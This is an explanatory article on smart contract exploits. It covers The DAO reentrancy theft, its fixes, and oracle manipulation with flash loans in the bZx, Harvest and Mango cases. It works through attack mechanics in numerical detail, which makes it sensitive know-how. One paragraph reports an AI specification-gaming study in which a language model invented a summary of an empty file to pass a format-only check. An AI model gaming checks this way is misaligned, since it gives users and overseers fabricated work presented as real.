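# When smart contract code does what nobody meant: exploits, forks, votes and court rulings

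## What a smart contract is and what "code is law" means

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. People use smart contracts to lend, borrow, insure, bet and exchange digital currencies. Lending, trading and similar services that run this way are collectively called decentralised finance, or DeFi. The program carries out its instructions whether or not anyone intended the result, even though the word "contract" suggests an agreement between people. When the result is unintended, somebody usually gains money and somebody else loses it.

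Programmers, investors and judges have argued since 2016 over whether a smart contract's text or its intent should count. The text is the rules as the deployed code carries them out. The intent is what the authors or users meant the contract to do, as documents, interfaces, comments and common practice show.

### The shared record

A blockchain is a public database shared by many computers, called nodes. New entries are added in batches called blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic reference to the one before it. Anyone who changed an old entry would have to change every later block too, and get the rest of the network to accept the result. Most of the disputes concern Ethereum, a blockchain designed from the start to run programs. *Technical intro to Ethereum* (2026), part of the project's own documentation, describes Ethereum as a single computer whose state everyone agrees on,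 because every node keeps a copy of that state.

The record consists of accounts, each with a balance in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. *Ethereum accounts*, from the same documentation, distinguishes two kinds. A person controls a user account with a private key, a long secret number used to produce signatures, and anyone who has the key can spend the ether. A smart contract also has an account and a balance, but it has no key, and its code alone determines what leaves the account. A contract acts only when a transaction reaches it. A transaction begins as a signed request from a user account, either to send ether or to run one of a contract's functions. One contract can call another, so a single request may set off a long chain of actions.

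Ethereum charges a fee for every step of computation, measured in units called gas. The fee pays for the work and stops anyone from jamming the network with an endless loop. *Gas and fees* gives the example of a plain transfer, which takes 21,000 units. At a base price of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit and a tip of 2 gwei, the sender pays 21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. The network destroys the base part, and the tip goes to whoever adds the transaction to the record. A transaction takes effect completely or not at all, so if it runs out of gas halfway, the network undoes all its changes, but the sender still loses the fee.

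The participants who propose and confirm blocks are the validators. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, each of them deposits 32 ETH as security. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one at random to propose a block, and other validators run its transactions again and vote on the result. A validator who cheats, for instance by proposing two blocks for the same slot, can lose the deposit. Once validators with two-thirds of all deposited ether have backed a stretch of the chain, it counts as final, and an attacker who wanted to reverse it would have to sacrifice at least a third of the total. (This system dates from September 2022. Before then "miners" did the job by spending computing power.)

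Validators check the signature, the sender's funds, and whether the new balances follow from the old ones under the contract's code. They do not check what the contract's author intended, so a payment that results from a typing error is as valid as any other.

Correcting the error afterwards is hard because nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the chain. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes several ways round this. In the popular one, users deal with a "proxy" contract that holds the money and the records but not the rules. The proxy stores the address of a second contract and applies that contract's rules. To change the rules, the developers deploy a new second contract and replace the address. The old code stays on the chain, but users must now trust whoever can replace the address, and unchangeable code was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary. Some projects require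 several key-holders to approve a change, or impose a delay so that users who dislike it can leave first, though the delay also holds up urgent repairs.

### One deposit and one withdrawal

Wrapped Ether, or WETH, is about as simple as a useful contract gets. Its code is 51 lines long, according to Tong's *Formally Verifying the World's Most Popular Smart Contract*. The contract takes in ether and issues tokens one for one, because many DeFi contracts handle tokens in a standard format more easily than ether itself.

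Suppose Alice wants to deposit 5 ether. She signs a transaction that calls the contract's deposit function, with 5 ether attached. When the transaction enters a block, the contract's ether balance rises by 5, and the code adds 5 to the entry beside Alice's address in a table of balances. The contract's account now holds the ether, and that entry is Alice's only claim to it. Later she calls the withdraw function with the number 2. The code checks that 2 is no more than her entry of 5, reduces the entry to 3 and sends 2 ether to her address. If she had asked for 6, the check would have failed and no ether would have moved except her transaction fee.

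In symbols, let b(a) be the table entry for address a, and W the ether that the contract holds:

- Deposit of v by a: b(a) becomes b(a) + v, and W becomes W + v.
- Withdrawal of v by a, allowed only if v ≤ b(a): b(a) becomes b(a) − v, and W becomes W − v.

Both rules keep the sum of all entries equal to W, and so do transfers between holders. Tong tried to prove that this equality always holds, using the theorem prover Z3, but Z3 returned a counterexample. Ethereum has an instruction, SELFDESTRUCT, that lets a contract send its ether to any address without calling a function there. Sending ether to WETH this way increases W without changing any entry in the table. WETH's function for reporting the number of tokens in existence returns W, so it can report too many.

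Nobody loses anything as a result. Tong then proved a weaker property, that the tokens never exceed the ether behind them, and that a depositor can always withdraw. Still, the behavior of a 51-line contract had differed from what was intended, through a mechanism that appears nowhere in its code. A worse error would have had wide effects, because when Tong wrote, over 7 percent of all Ethereum transactions to date had involved WETH, and large services such as the exchange Uniswap relied on it internally.

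### When the rules are also the enforcement

The Ethereum documentation's guide for general readers, *Introduction to smart contracts* (2026), uses a bet to show how a smart contract differs from an ordinary one. Alice bets Bob 10 dollars that she will win a bicycle race. She wins, but Bob refuses to pay, claiming that she cheated. Alice must then persuade Bob or, in the end, a judge, who would examine the agreement and what happened before deciding whether to order payment. A smart contract could instead collect both stakes before the race and pay the winner automatically. Because a smart contract has no access to facts outside the blockchain, a source called an oracle would have to supply the result of the race. According to the guide, one advantage of smart contracts is that code gives the same result every time, whereas two judges may read the same contract differently.

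The drawback is that nobody can object to a wrong rule before the payment is made. When a judge reads a paper contract, somebody can notice that the words misstate the deal, but a smart contract's code both states the rule and enforces it. A party who hopes to profit from a mistake in a paper contract typically has to ask for the money and may be refused, whereas with the same mistake in a smart contract, that party already has the money and the people who meant something else have to try to get it back.

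Smart contract code is public, but few users are in a position to protect themselves by reading it. The same guide warns of "blind signing", in which people approve a transaction without understanding what it will do. This happens often because transaction data is so hard to read. Users rely instead on what a website or wallet application shows them, which may not match the code.

Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, saw the vending machine as its ancestor. A customer puts in coins and the machine releases a snack, with no clerk present. His essay *Smart Contracts* (1996) proposed going further by embedding contracts in all sorts of valuable property under digital control. In 1997 he added a condition to the vending machine example: the money in the till should be less than the cost of breaking in. The machine can then be imperfect, as long as it isn't worth robbing.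 A large smart contract can fail that condition badly, because it may hold millions, and someone who finds an error in its rules may be able to break in for little more than the transaction fee, known as gas.

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a second page written for developers, presents the vending machine as a program. The machine starts with 100 cupcakes, and its purchase function accepts an order only if the payment is at least the number of cupcakes times 1 ether. If the programmer had forgotten the multiplication, the function would accept any order with a payment of at least 1 ether, and a buyer could get all 100 cupcakes for the price of one. A shopkeeper who saw a real machine do this would unplug it, but the contract would process the order like any other, the validators would confirm it, and the stock could be gone within seconds. If the contract dispensed money instead, the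 first person to notice the same mistake could use it to take money.

The published example is harmless as a teaching text, but it has gaps. The code checks only that the buyer has paid at least the price, so someone who sends 5 ether for one cupcake gets no change. It also has no function for withdrawing the money, so the owner could never collect the earnings.

Those gaps are merely bad design. Getting the hundred cupcakes for 1 ether would be an exploit, which means using a contract in a way that its code accepts but its authors did not intend, so that the user gains and others lose. AI research has a closely related concept called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning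 Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes one test in which a language model had to summarise an article whose file was empty. The model found that the automatic check covered only the format of the answer, and submitted an invented summary in the right format.

### How "code is law" changed its meaning

People who defend exploits often cite the phrase "code is law", which is older than blockchains and began as a warning. *The Code Is the Law*, a 1999 column preserved by Tech Insider, used it to mean that the internet's architecture matters as much as legislation in defining and defeating liberties. The column advised activists to monitor the code.

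The phrase is most closely associated with Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that software and hardware regulate behaviour by determining what is easy, hard or impossible. The internet's basic protocols carried data without revealing who had sent it or what it contained, which made it difficult both to censor speech and to act against child pornography. But this could change, and companies were already building systems to identify users. Such a system could confirm only that a visitor was an adult, or it could also disclose the visitor's name, address and citizenship. Programmers would choose between these designs under whatever commercial or legal pressure they faced. Lessig wanted the public to have a part in the decision and to test code against constitutional values, as it tests acts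 of Congress. He called code law to explain why it needed scrutiny, and did not argue that an outcome was legitimate because a program allowed it.

*We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes how "code is law" then became a bolder claim, that code creates enforceable rights simply by running. The claim combined the ideology of the cypherpunks, who saw cryptography as a defence against the state, with blockchain technology that could hold and transfer property without a court or a bank. Some scholars wrote of a *lex cryptographia*, a regime of self-executing contracts independent of any legal system. One prominent seller of digital collectibles told buyers that their ownership was "mediated entirely by the Smart Contract and the Ethereum Network". Eventually litigants used the phrase as a defence in court, arguing that whatever the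 protocol permits is lawful.

"Code is law" also has a milder meaning. Blockworks' *‘Code is law,’ revisited, in new feature doc* (2025) quotes Fabian Vogelsteller, an Ethereum developer, who explains it as the idea that the rules, once set, can no longer change. The drawback, he adds, is that if nobody owns the system, nobody can repair it. This is a claim about what is possible, which makes it close to Lessig's, while the bold version holds that whatever a contract's code permits is legitimate and final. The two are easy to confuse because a transfer that nobody can reverse will stand whether or not people think it should. Ethereum's users learned in 2016 that reversal was not quite impossible, after an exploiter had taken a large part of the money in The DAO, an investment fund written as a smart contract.

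## How reentrancy emptied The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund without managers, whose investors voted on where their ether went. It grew out of an effort to raise money for Slock.it, a German start-up that made locks people could open by paying over the blockchain. Jentzsch (2016), in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, recounts how the company wrote a simple crowdfunding contract, then gave token buyers a vote on how Slock.it would spend the money, then gave them control of the money itself. Under the final plan, Slock.it would be only one of many companies that could ask the fund for support.

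The contract went live on 30 April 2016. Investors received 100 voting tokens for every ether they paid in. If a funding proposal won a vote in which holders of at least 20 percent of the tokens took part, the contract sent the ether without anyone's signature. After four weeks it held about 12 million ether by lead developer Jentzsch's count, worth roughly 150 million dollars. Junion's *The DAO hack* (2021) gives 12.7 million ether, and says Jentzsch had expected about five million dollars. The contract held some 14 percent of all the ether in existence. Gerard's *The DAO* gives the number of investors as 11,000.

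Probably few of those investors had read the code, but they agreed to be bound by it. The fund's website described in English how everything worked, but the law firm Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* (2020) reports that participants accepted that no explanation on the site modified the terms in the code. If the two conflicted, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation." Paper contracts often include a clause that ranks one document above another, but this clause ranked a program above every document, including those that explained the program's purpose.

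### The way out

A majority of token holders could vote to spend everybody's ether on a project that a minority thought worthless. To protect the minority, the developers gave members a way to leave, called splitting. A member filed a split proposal, waited seven days, and then called the splitDAO function, which moved the member's share of the ether into a new "child DAO" running the same code. The ether had to stay there for 27 days. After that, a member who was alone in the child DAO could propose to pay out its whole contents, vote for the proposal with 100 percent of the tokens, and collect the payout.

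The procedure was roundabout, but Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), a blog post published during the token sale, describes it as the only workable way for investors to get their ether out. The DAO had no simple withdrawal function like the one in WETH.

Koutavas, Lin and Tzevelekos (2025), in *Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics*, reproduce splitDAO in a current version of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts. The function does five things, in this order:

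1. It checks that the caller holds tokens and voted for this split, that the voting period is over and the period for carrying out the split is still open, and that the caller has not voted on something else in the meantime.
2. It computes the caller's share of the ether.
3. It sends that share to the child DAO, which issues new tokens to the caller.
4. It pays the caller any reward due from the fund's earnings.
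5. It subtracts the caller's tokens from the total and sets the caller's balance to zero.

The share follows a simple formula. A caller with b tokens moves

f = b × E / T

where E is the ether in the fund and T the number of tokens. The contract recorded E and T once for each split and did not update them as ether left.

The order of the steps makes no difference for an ordinary member. The reward payment creates the problem, because paying a contract on Ethereum also calls that contract. When ether arrives, the receiving contract's "fallback function" runs, and the program that sent the ether waits for it to finish. A contract could call splitDAO, and its author could put anything in the fallback function, including another call to splitDAO.

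At that moment the share had already gone to the child DAO, but the contract's records still showed the caller's tokens. The checks therefore passed a second time, the formula gave the same f, and the same amount of ether moved again. Another reward payment followed and ran the fallback function, which called splitDAO again. Calling a contract again before its first call has finished, while its records are out of date, is known as reentrancy. *SoK* (2025), a review of real attacks on smart contracts, adds the condition that the vulnerable contract sets no limit on the gas it passes with the call, which leaves the recipient enough gas to do more than record the payment.

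The attack hardly depended on the size of the reward. The DAO had earned nothing yet, and the payments that triggered the repeated calls were 0.00000002 ether each. The line that made the call, commented "be nice, and get his rewards" in the original code, ran regardless of the amount, so even a reward of zero would have worked.

### A pool of 100

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether against 100 tokens, and the attacker owns 10 of the tokens. A normal split would move 10 ether (10 × 100 / 100). The attacker's contract instead makes splitDAO run five times, each run inside the one before, and then stops.

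| Moment | Ether in the pool | Ether in the child DAO | Attacker's recorded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Run 1 has sent its share | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Run 2 has sent its share | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Run 3 has sent its share | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Run 4 has sent its share | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Run 5 has sent its share | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| All five runs have finished | 50 | 50 | 0 |

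The runs finish in reverse order. The innermost one cancels the attacker's 10 tokens, and the other four find a balance of zero and cancel nothing. The attacker has moved 50 ether with tokens that entitled them to only 10. The other members still hold 90 tokens, which should be backed by 90 ether, but only 50 ether is left. In WETH, the contract's ether and the owner's recorded balance always fall together, but here the ether fell five times and the attacker's token balance fell only once.

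The attacker could repeat the theft because The DAO let members transfer tokens to one another. Koutavas and colleagues explain that during the innermost reward payment, the attacker's contract sends its 10 tokens to a second contract that the attacker also controls. When the five runs finish, they set to zero a balance that is already zero, and the second contract keeps the 10 tokens. Having voted for the same split, it can now start the process again. E and T have not changed in The DAO's records, so each run again moves 10 ether, and one more transaction with five runs empties the pool.

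An attacker who makes m transactions with n runs in each collects m × n × f. Without the transfer, the loss would still have been serious, but it could not have exceeded n × f.

### 17 June 2016

The attacker's split proposal was number 59, titled "Lonely, so lonely". Nobody else joined it, which was normal because members who wanted their money back usually split off alone. The seven days passed, and on 17 June ether began to leave The DAO at a rate Junion puts at eight million dollars an hour.

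Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so a single transaction could not keep repeating the withdrawal forever. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (Casale-Brunet and Mattavelli, 2023) gives a depth of up to 29 recursive calls. *Time-Travel Investigation* (2020), a paper on detecting attacks in Ethereum's history, traces one of the transactions and counts 185 internal transactions from a single request. The count is that high because each round passes through several contracts.

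The amount per call is less certain. Kobayashi, a user of the question-and-answer site Ethereum Stack Exchange, puts it at 237.62 ether, repeated 27,996 times. That would total about 6.65 million ether, far more than the attacker took, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. If the amount is right, about 15,300 transfers would account for the loss. At 29 transfers per transaction, that is a little over 500 transactions.

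The attacker drained a well-established total of about 3.6 million ether, close to 30 percent of the fund. Its dollar value depends on when the ether is priced. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, reports that the price of ether fell from over 21 dollars to about 13 as the news spread. Later accounts put the loss at 50 to 60 million dollars. The drain stopped after about six hours, when the attacker's transactions began to fail for reasons that Junion describes as unknown.

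The exploit involved no fault in Ethereum itself. The miners had run the code as written and recorded the results. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, wrote in a notice the same day, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), that the problem affected The DAO specifically.

The notice also said that all the stolen ether sat in a child DAO, and that the 27-day rule applied to the attacker too. After that, the attacker would have needed a further proposal to get the ether out, which would take another two weeks according to Junion, or another 34 days according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). The delay, which had annoyed investors who wanted to leave, gave Ethereum's users time to agree on a change to the blockchain itself that reversed the theft on 20 July.

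In the meantime, the remaining investors could not simply withdraw their ether, because splitting was the only exit and a child DAO had the same flaw as its parent. According to the same post, the attacker could follow members into their child DAOs and empty those too before the owners had time to replace the code.

### The warnings

Investors had three weeks' notice of problems with The DAO's design, though not of the flaw in splitDAO. On 27 May three researchers, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer, published their call for a moratorium. Zamfir was one of The DAO's curators, volunteers from the Ethereum community whom the fund had recruited as independent overseers. Among other problems, the researchers described a "stalking attack" on members who split. Because the split took place on a public blockchain, a hostile investor could follow a member into the child DAO and obstruct the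 withdrawal. This attack relied on joining someone else's split and had nothing to do with the order of the lines in splitDAO.

The reentrancy problem was also public knowledge. The security firm Least Authority had identified it in an audit of Ethereum's virtual machine, the part of the software that runs contracts. On 9 June the programmer Peter Vessenes warned in a blog post that almost any contract that tracked users' balances was probably vulnerable to it. Slock.it replied on 12 June with a post whose title, quoted by Gerard, began "No DAO funds at risk".

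The developers had found the pattern in their own code. The function that pays the rewards, withdrawRewardFor, sent the money before recording the payment, so they swapped the lines. But this fix went into version 1.1 of the software, and the ether was held in a version 1.0 contract that nobody could edit. Members would have needed about two weeks of voting to move to new code. Daian (2016) observes in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* that while the developers were still claiming victory, the attacker was preparing to use the function they had just fixed.

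The code suggests that the small fix would not have prevented the theft, though Junion thinks it could have. In version 1.1, a repeated call would have treated the reward as already paid and computed a new reward of zero. But it would still have sent a payment of zero, which would have run the attacker's fallback function. That function could then have called splitDAO again before the balance was updated. The developers had made the inner function safe by itself, but an attacker could still use it to exploit splitDAO.

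This may explain why so many reviewers missed the flaw. Someone who reads a program one function at a time will see splitDAO call a function that looks harmless, and move on. The designer of Solidity had even reviewed the code for Slock.it. Jentzsch writes that the developers had deliberately kept the code simple.

### "An explicitly coded feature"

On 18 June a letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. The writer claimed to have studied the code and found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and thanked The DAO for a reward of 3,641,694 ether. The writer quoted the clause that gave the code precedence over all descriptions, said a law firm had confirmed that the action was legal, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped to freeze or seize the ether.

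Anyone could have written the letter attributed to the attacker. CryptoCoinsNews reported Buterin's objection that its cryptographic signature began with a byte that no standard encoding uses, and Junion says the signature was invalid. Gerard thinks the author was probably trolling. The letter is therefore not reliable evidence of the attacker's motives, but people went on debating its argument, which doesn't depend on who wrote it.

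It contains two arguments. One is that the developers included the feature on purpose, to encourage members to set up child DAOs. This is hardly credible, because splitDAO ends by setting the caller's balance to zero, which makes sense only if each member is meant to receive a share once. The developers had also titled their fix to the reward function "Protect against recursive withdrawRewardFor attack", which suggests they did not intend to allow recursive withdrawals.

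The other argument is that the payment was within the terms, whatever anyone intended, because the investors had agreed that the code contained all the terms and the code paid out 3.6 million ether. Critics of The DAO found this hard to dismiss. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, published on the day of the theft, questions whether "hack" is the right word. It argues that calling some behaviour unwanted requires a specification of the wanted behaviour, and The DAO had none apart from the code, which contained hardly any comments. It adds that if the attacker had lost money through a mistake, the developers would have kept it and told him that this was how programmed money worked.

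Slock.it can fairly be criticized for working without a specification, but the lack of one did not leave everyone unable to tell a bug from a feature. English explanations existed, although the terms ranked them below the code, and token buyers knew what a split was for. However, The DAO had no agreement that either the explanations or this shared understanding counted.

### Putting the lines in the right order

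The standard fix is to reorder the steps so that a function first checks whether the caller is entitled to the payment, then updates the contract's records, and only then sends anything or calls another contract. This pattern is called "checks-effects-interactions". WETH's withdrawal function follows it, so a recipient who calls back in cannot draw the same ether again, because their balance has already been reduced. In the toy pool, this order would reduce the attacker's recorded tokens from 10 to 0 before the second call.

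The other common repair is a lock. The function sets a marker when it starts and clears it when it ends, and any call that arrives while the marker is set fails. The lock protects only the functions that have it. Koutavas and colleagues tested this on The DAO with YulTracer, a program that works through the possible sequences of calls between a contract and the outside world, up to a chosen limit. With a lock on splitDAO alone, YulTracer still found a way to drain the fund. The attacker could no longer call splitDAO during the reward payment, but could call the transfer function and move the tokens to a second contract after the ether they stood for had left. In the toy pool, this attack yields 10 ether per transaction rather than 50 and leaves the 10 tokens intact each time. When the researchers also moved the reward payment below the line that sets the balance to zero, YulTracer found no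 further attack within its limits.

Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* advises programmers to make outside calls last and, where that is impossible, to lock every function in the contract, not just the one making the call. It shows how little room for error there is with a 31-line token contract, in which every function first checks that the contract holds at least as much ether as its records require. An attacker could start a withdrawal, deposit the same ether again before the withdrawal finished, and transfer the credit to another address. The contract would then hold more ether than its records showed, which the check allowed, and the attacker could take the surplus. Locks can also fail if the compiler translates them incorrectly, as later happened with Vyper, another contract language.

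The post suggests that Ethereum could forbid re-entry unless a contract expressly allows it. That would have stopped the attack on The DAO. But some contracts need re-entry to work, and they can still go wrong. PredyPool, a contract that lent tokens to traders, lost about 440,000 dollars this way on 14 May 2024.

PredyPool kept all its tokens in one vault but divided the accounts by trading pair, for instance WETH against USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. During a trade it deliberately handed control to the trader's contract, which could borrow tokens from the vault and return what it did not need. At the end, it checked that the vault was whole. The attack went as follows:

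1. The attacker registered a second WETH–USDC pair, beside the one into which lenders had already paid their tokens.
2. The attacker opened a trade on the new pair and, once in control, borrowed the lenders' WETH and USDC from the common vault.
3. Still within the same trade, the attacker paid the tokens back through the function for lenders' deposits, which credited them to the new pair.
4. The closing check compared the vault's total of each token with what it should have been. Nothing was missing, so the trade went through.
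5. In a later transaction the attacker withdrew the "deposit".

The deposit function had a lock, but the trade function did not, so the lock was open when the attacker's call arrived. The contract checked each token's total but not who owned the tokens. The order of the lines was not the main problem, and the records were not out of date in the way The DAO's were.

Automatic tools do not always show whether a contract is vulnerable. Koutavas and colleagues cite a survey that lists more than ninety such tools, yet when they ran Slither, a widely used one, on The DAO's code, it gave essentially the same warnings for the vulnerable and corrected versions, so a developer could not have told from the output that the flaw had been fixed. YulTracer did distinguish the two versions, and it also found the PredyPool attack, though someone first had to write down what the contract was supposed to guarantee,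 as a condition the program could test.

On the day of the theft, Buterin wrote that programmers should avoid putting more than about ten million dollars into a contract until they had better tools and more experience.

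## How manipulated prices make a contract pay out too much

The DAO lost its ether because its records were out of date when it paid. A contract with accurate records can still pay out too much if it relies on an outside number that somebody has tampered with. In DeFi, that number is usually a price, and the contract is often a lender.

Users deposit assets in a lending contract to earn interest, and the contract lends those assets to other users. Because a borrower is only an address, the contract cannot check their income or sue for repayment, so it takes collateral first. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual requirement as 125 to 150 percent of the loan. Borrowers who do not repay then lose collateral worth more than the loan, and the contract can sell it to repay the depositors.

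To apply the rule, the contract needs a value for the collateral, which the blockchain does not contain. The programmers therefore connect the contract to an oracle, the same kind of outside source that would have reported the winner of Alice's bicycle race. They intend to lend less than the collateral would sell for, but the code limits the loan to a fraction of the price that one source reports. For ether, the code does nearly what they intend, because so many people trade it that nobody can easily shift the price. But a single buyer may be able to multiply the price of a token that hardly anyone trades. Oracle manipulation means changing what an oracle reports so that a contract acts on the altered information.

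### A price that one buyer can quadruple

Some lending contracts have taken their prices directly from decentralised exchanges such as Uniswap. These exchanges do not match buyers with sellers. Each market is a pool of two assets, and anyone can trade with the pool. The simplest design follows the constant-product rule:

x · y = k

Here x is the amount of one asset in the pool, y is the amount of the other, and k is a number that every trade must leave unchanged. The price of the first asset is y / x. Each purchase of the first asset leaves less of it in the pool and more of the other, so the next unit costs more than the last.

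Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars, and charges no fees. The price is 100 dollars, and k is 100 million. An attacker pays in 100,000 dollars. With 200,000 dollars in the pool, the rule requires 500 tokens to remain, so the attacker receives the other 500, at an average of 200 dollars each. The price for the next buyer is now 200,000 / 500 = 400 dollars. In general, adding D dollars to a pool that holds y dollars multiplies the price by

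m = (1 + D / y)²

A lending contract uses this pool as its oracle and lends up to 50 percent of the value of any tokens it receives as collateral. The attacker already owns another 1,000 tokens, worth 100,000 dollars before the manipulation, which would normally allow a loan of 50,000. At the new price, the contract values them at 400,000 dollars and will lend up to 200,000. The attacker borrows the full amount, sells the 500 tokens back to the pool, and never repays the loan.

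| Moment | Tokens in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Token price | Attacker's cash, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0 |
| After buying 500 tokens | 500 | 200,000 | 400 | −100,000 |
| After taking the loan | 500 | 200,000 | 400 | +100,000 |
| After selling the 500 tokens back | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | +200,000 |

The attacker ends with 200,000 dollars in cash and gives up collateral worth 100,000, for a profit of 100,000. The depositors are left with the collateral and a debt of twice its value that nobody will repay. The attacker recovered all the money spent on pushing up the price by selling the tokens back along the same curve.

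If C is the honest value of the collateral, L the loan limit and m the price multiple, the contract lends LmC and the attacker abandons C:

profit = LmC − C = C(Lm − 1)

The attack is profitable once m exceeds 1 / L. With a 50 percent limit, the price only has to more than double, which takes about 41,400 dollars in this pool. Beyond that point, the profit rises with the amount of collateral until the contract has nothing left to lend. If the contract holds A dollars, the profit cannot exceed A − C.

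Other traders make the attack harder than this. While the pool's price is 400 dollars, anyone who can buy the token elsewhere for 100 will sell it to the pool. If they pushed the price back down to 100 before the attacker sold, the attacker could sell the 500 tokens to the pool for only 33,333 dollars, and the profit would fall from 100,000 dollars to 33,333.

### Capital for one transaction

A flash loan removes that risk, and the need for money as well. The borrower puts up no collateral but must repay the loan within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction is undone, including the loan, so the lender can't lose money unless its own code has a flaw. Anyone may therefore borrow the lender's entire pool. Aave, a large lending platform, had more than a billion dollars available this way in September 2020, according to Qin and colleagues, and charged 0.09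 percent. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, leaves out such charges and gives the transaction fee as the only cost.

In the example, the attacker could start with no money. A flash loan of 200,000 dollars would cover the 500 tokens from the pool and the 1,000 collateral tokens, if another market sold the collateral tokens at 100 dollars each. The loan from the lending contract and the sale back to the pool would bring in 300,000 dollars. After repaying the flash loan and Aave's fee of 180 dollars, the attacker would keep 99,820 dollars, minus gas fees. Nobody else could trade between these steps, because they would all take place in one transaction.

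Most flash loans are not used in attacks. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020, mostly used for closing out bad loans and for arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets. One trader borrowed about two million dollars in USDC, exchanged it for another dollar token and back, and made about 16,000 dollars from the price difference.

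In February 2020, however, flash loans financed two attacks on bZx, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed money. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) counts both as oracle attacks, though the first, on 15 February, did not need a false price report. The attacker used 1,300 borrowed ether to open a bet on bZx that ether would fall against WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. For this bet, bZx sold 5,638 ether, most of it belonging to its lenders, in a Uniswap pool that contained only 2,818. It paid about 110 ether for each WBTC, three times the price before the trade. The attacker, who had borrowed 112 WBTC elsewhere, then sold them to the same pool at the distorted price. Over the next two days the attacker bought the WBTC back and ended up with a gain of 1,194 ether, while bZx's lenders lost 2,331. A check in bZx's code should have rejected the bet because it left the account owing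 more than it held, but the code did not call the check properly.

The attack of 18 February followed the example more closely. It involved sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, whose price bZx took from the exchanges Uniswap and Kyber.

1. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether and spent 4,418 of it on 1.1 million sUSD, partly on those two exchanges.
2. The purchases drove up the price. One ether had bought 268 sUSD, and now it bought about 108, so bZx valued each sUSD at roughly two and a half times its worth.
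3. The attacker deposited all the sUSD at bZx and borrowed 6,799 ether against it.
4. The attacker repaid the flash loan and had 2,381 ether left, about 635,000 dollars by the researchers' estimate. The transaction fee was 0.42 ether.

At its unmanipulated price, the sUSD was worth about 4,100 ether. With L = 1/1.5 (150 percent collateral) and m = 2.47, the formula gives a profit of roughly 2,660 ether. The attacker made less, mainly because the tokens bought to push up the price also served as the collateral. The attacker had paid about 319 ether more than those tokens were worth and could not sell them back.

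Neither attacker had chosen the most profitable amounts. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that found them in less than 13 milliseconds. With those amounts, the first attack could have earned $829,500 and the second $1.1 million.

Harvest Finance, which lost far more on 26 October 2020, was not a lender. It pooled users' deposits in vaults, invested them, and gave depositors shares in return. The share price depended partly on prices at Curve, an exchange for dollar tokens. The attacker took flash loans from Uniswap, shifted Curve's prices slightly, bought shares while the vault undervalued its holdings, reversed the shift, and cashed in the shares at the normal price. Repeating this brought in 26.6 million dollars, according to *Flashot* (2021). A lender with a 50 percent limit can survive a price that is wrong by half, but a vault pays its shareholders in full, so L is 1 in the formula.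 Any error in the attacker's favour is then profitable if it exceeds the fees, and a flash loan supplies enough money to make a small error worthwhile.

Such attacks soon became routine. *Flash Crash for Cash* examined ten attacks that exploited combinations of services, and nine of them used a flash loan to distort an oracle.

### Mango Markets, 11 October 2022

Avraham Eisenberg took more than 100 million dollars from Mango Markets without a flash loan. Mango was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people could trade with borrowed money, and its own token, MNGO, traded in small volumes. Eisenberg used futures, contracts whose value follows the price of a token, so he did not have to own the tokens he borrowed against.

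Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and had one sell the other a very large futures position in MNGO. He then bought MNGO itself on the three exchanges whose prices fed Mango's oracle. The price shot up, which raised the recorded value of the account that had bet on a rise. Mango accepted that unrealised gain as collateral. Eisenberg borrowed other cryptocurrencies against it and withdrew them, all within about half an hour. Once he stopped buying, MNGO fell back, and Mango was left with a nearly worthless position as security for the loans.

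Eisenberg needed the second account to take the other side of his trade, because hardly anyone else in so thin a market would have sold him a position that large. In a made-up example, account A sells account B a contract on a million tokens at 4 cents. If the reported price rises to 40 cents, B shows a gain of 360,000 dollars and A a loss of the same amount. Their owner has gained nothing overall, but can borrow against B's gain and abandon A. A's deposit covers only a fraction of its loss, so the rest falls on the exchange and its other users.

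Axios' *Crypto trader disputes talk of manipulation in Mango Markets case* reports that these facts were undisputed when the case reached a criminal court. A week after the trade, Eisenberg described it as "using the protocol as designed", even if the developers had not foreseen what their settings would allow. Mango's token holders voted on a settlement with him before prosecutors put him on trial.

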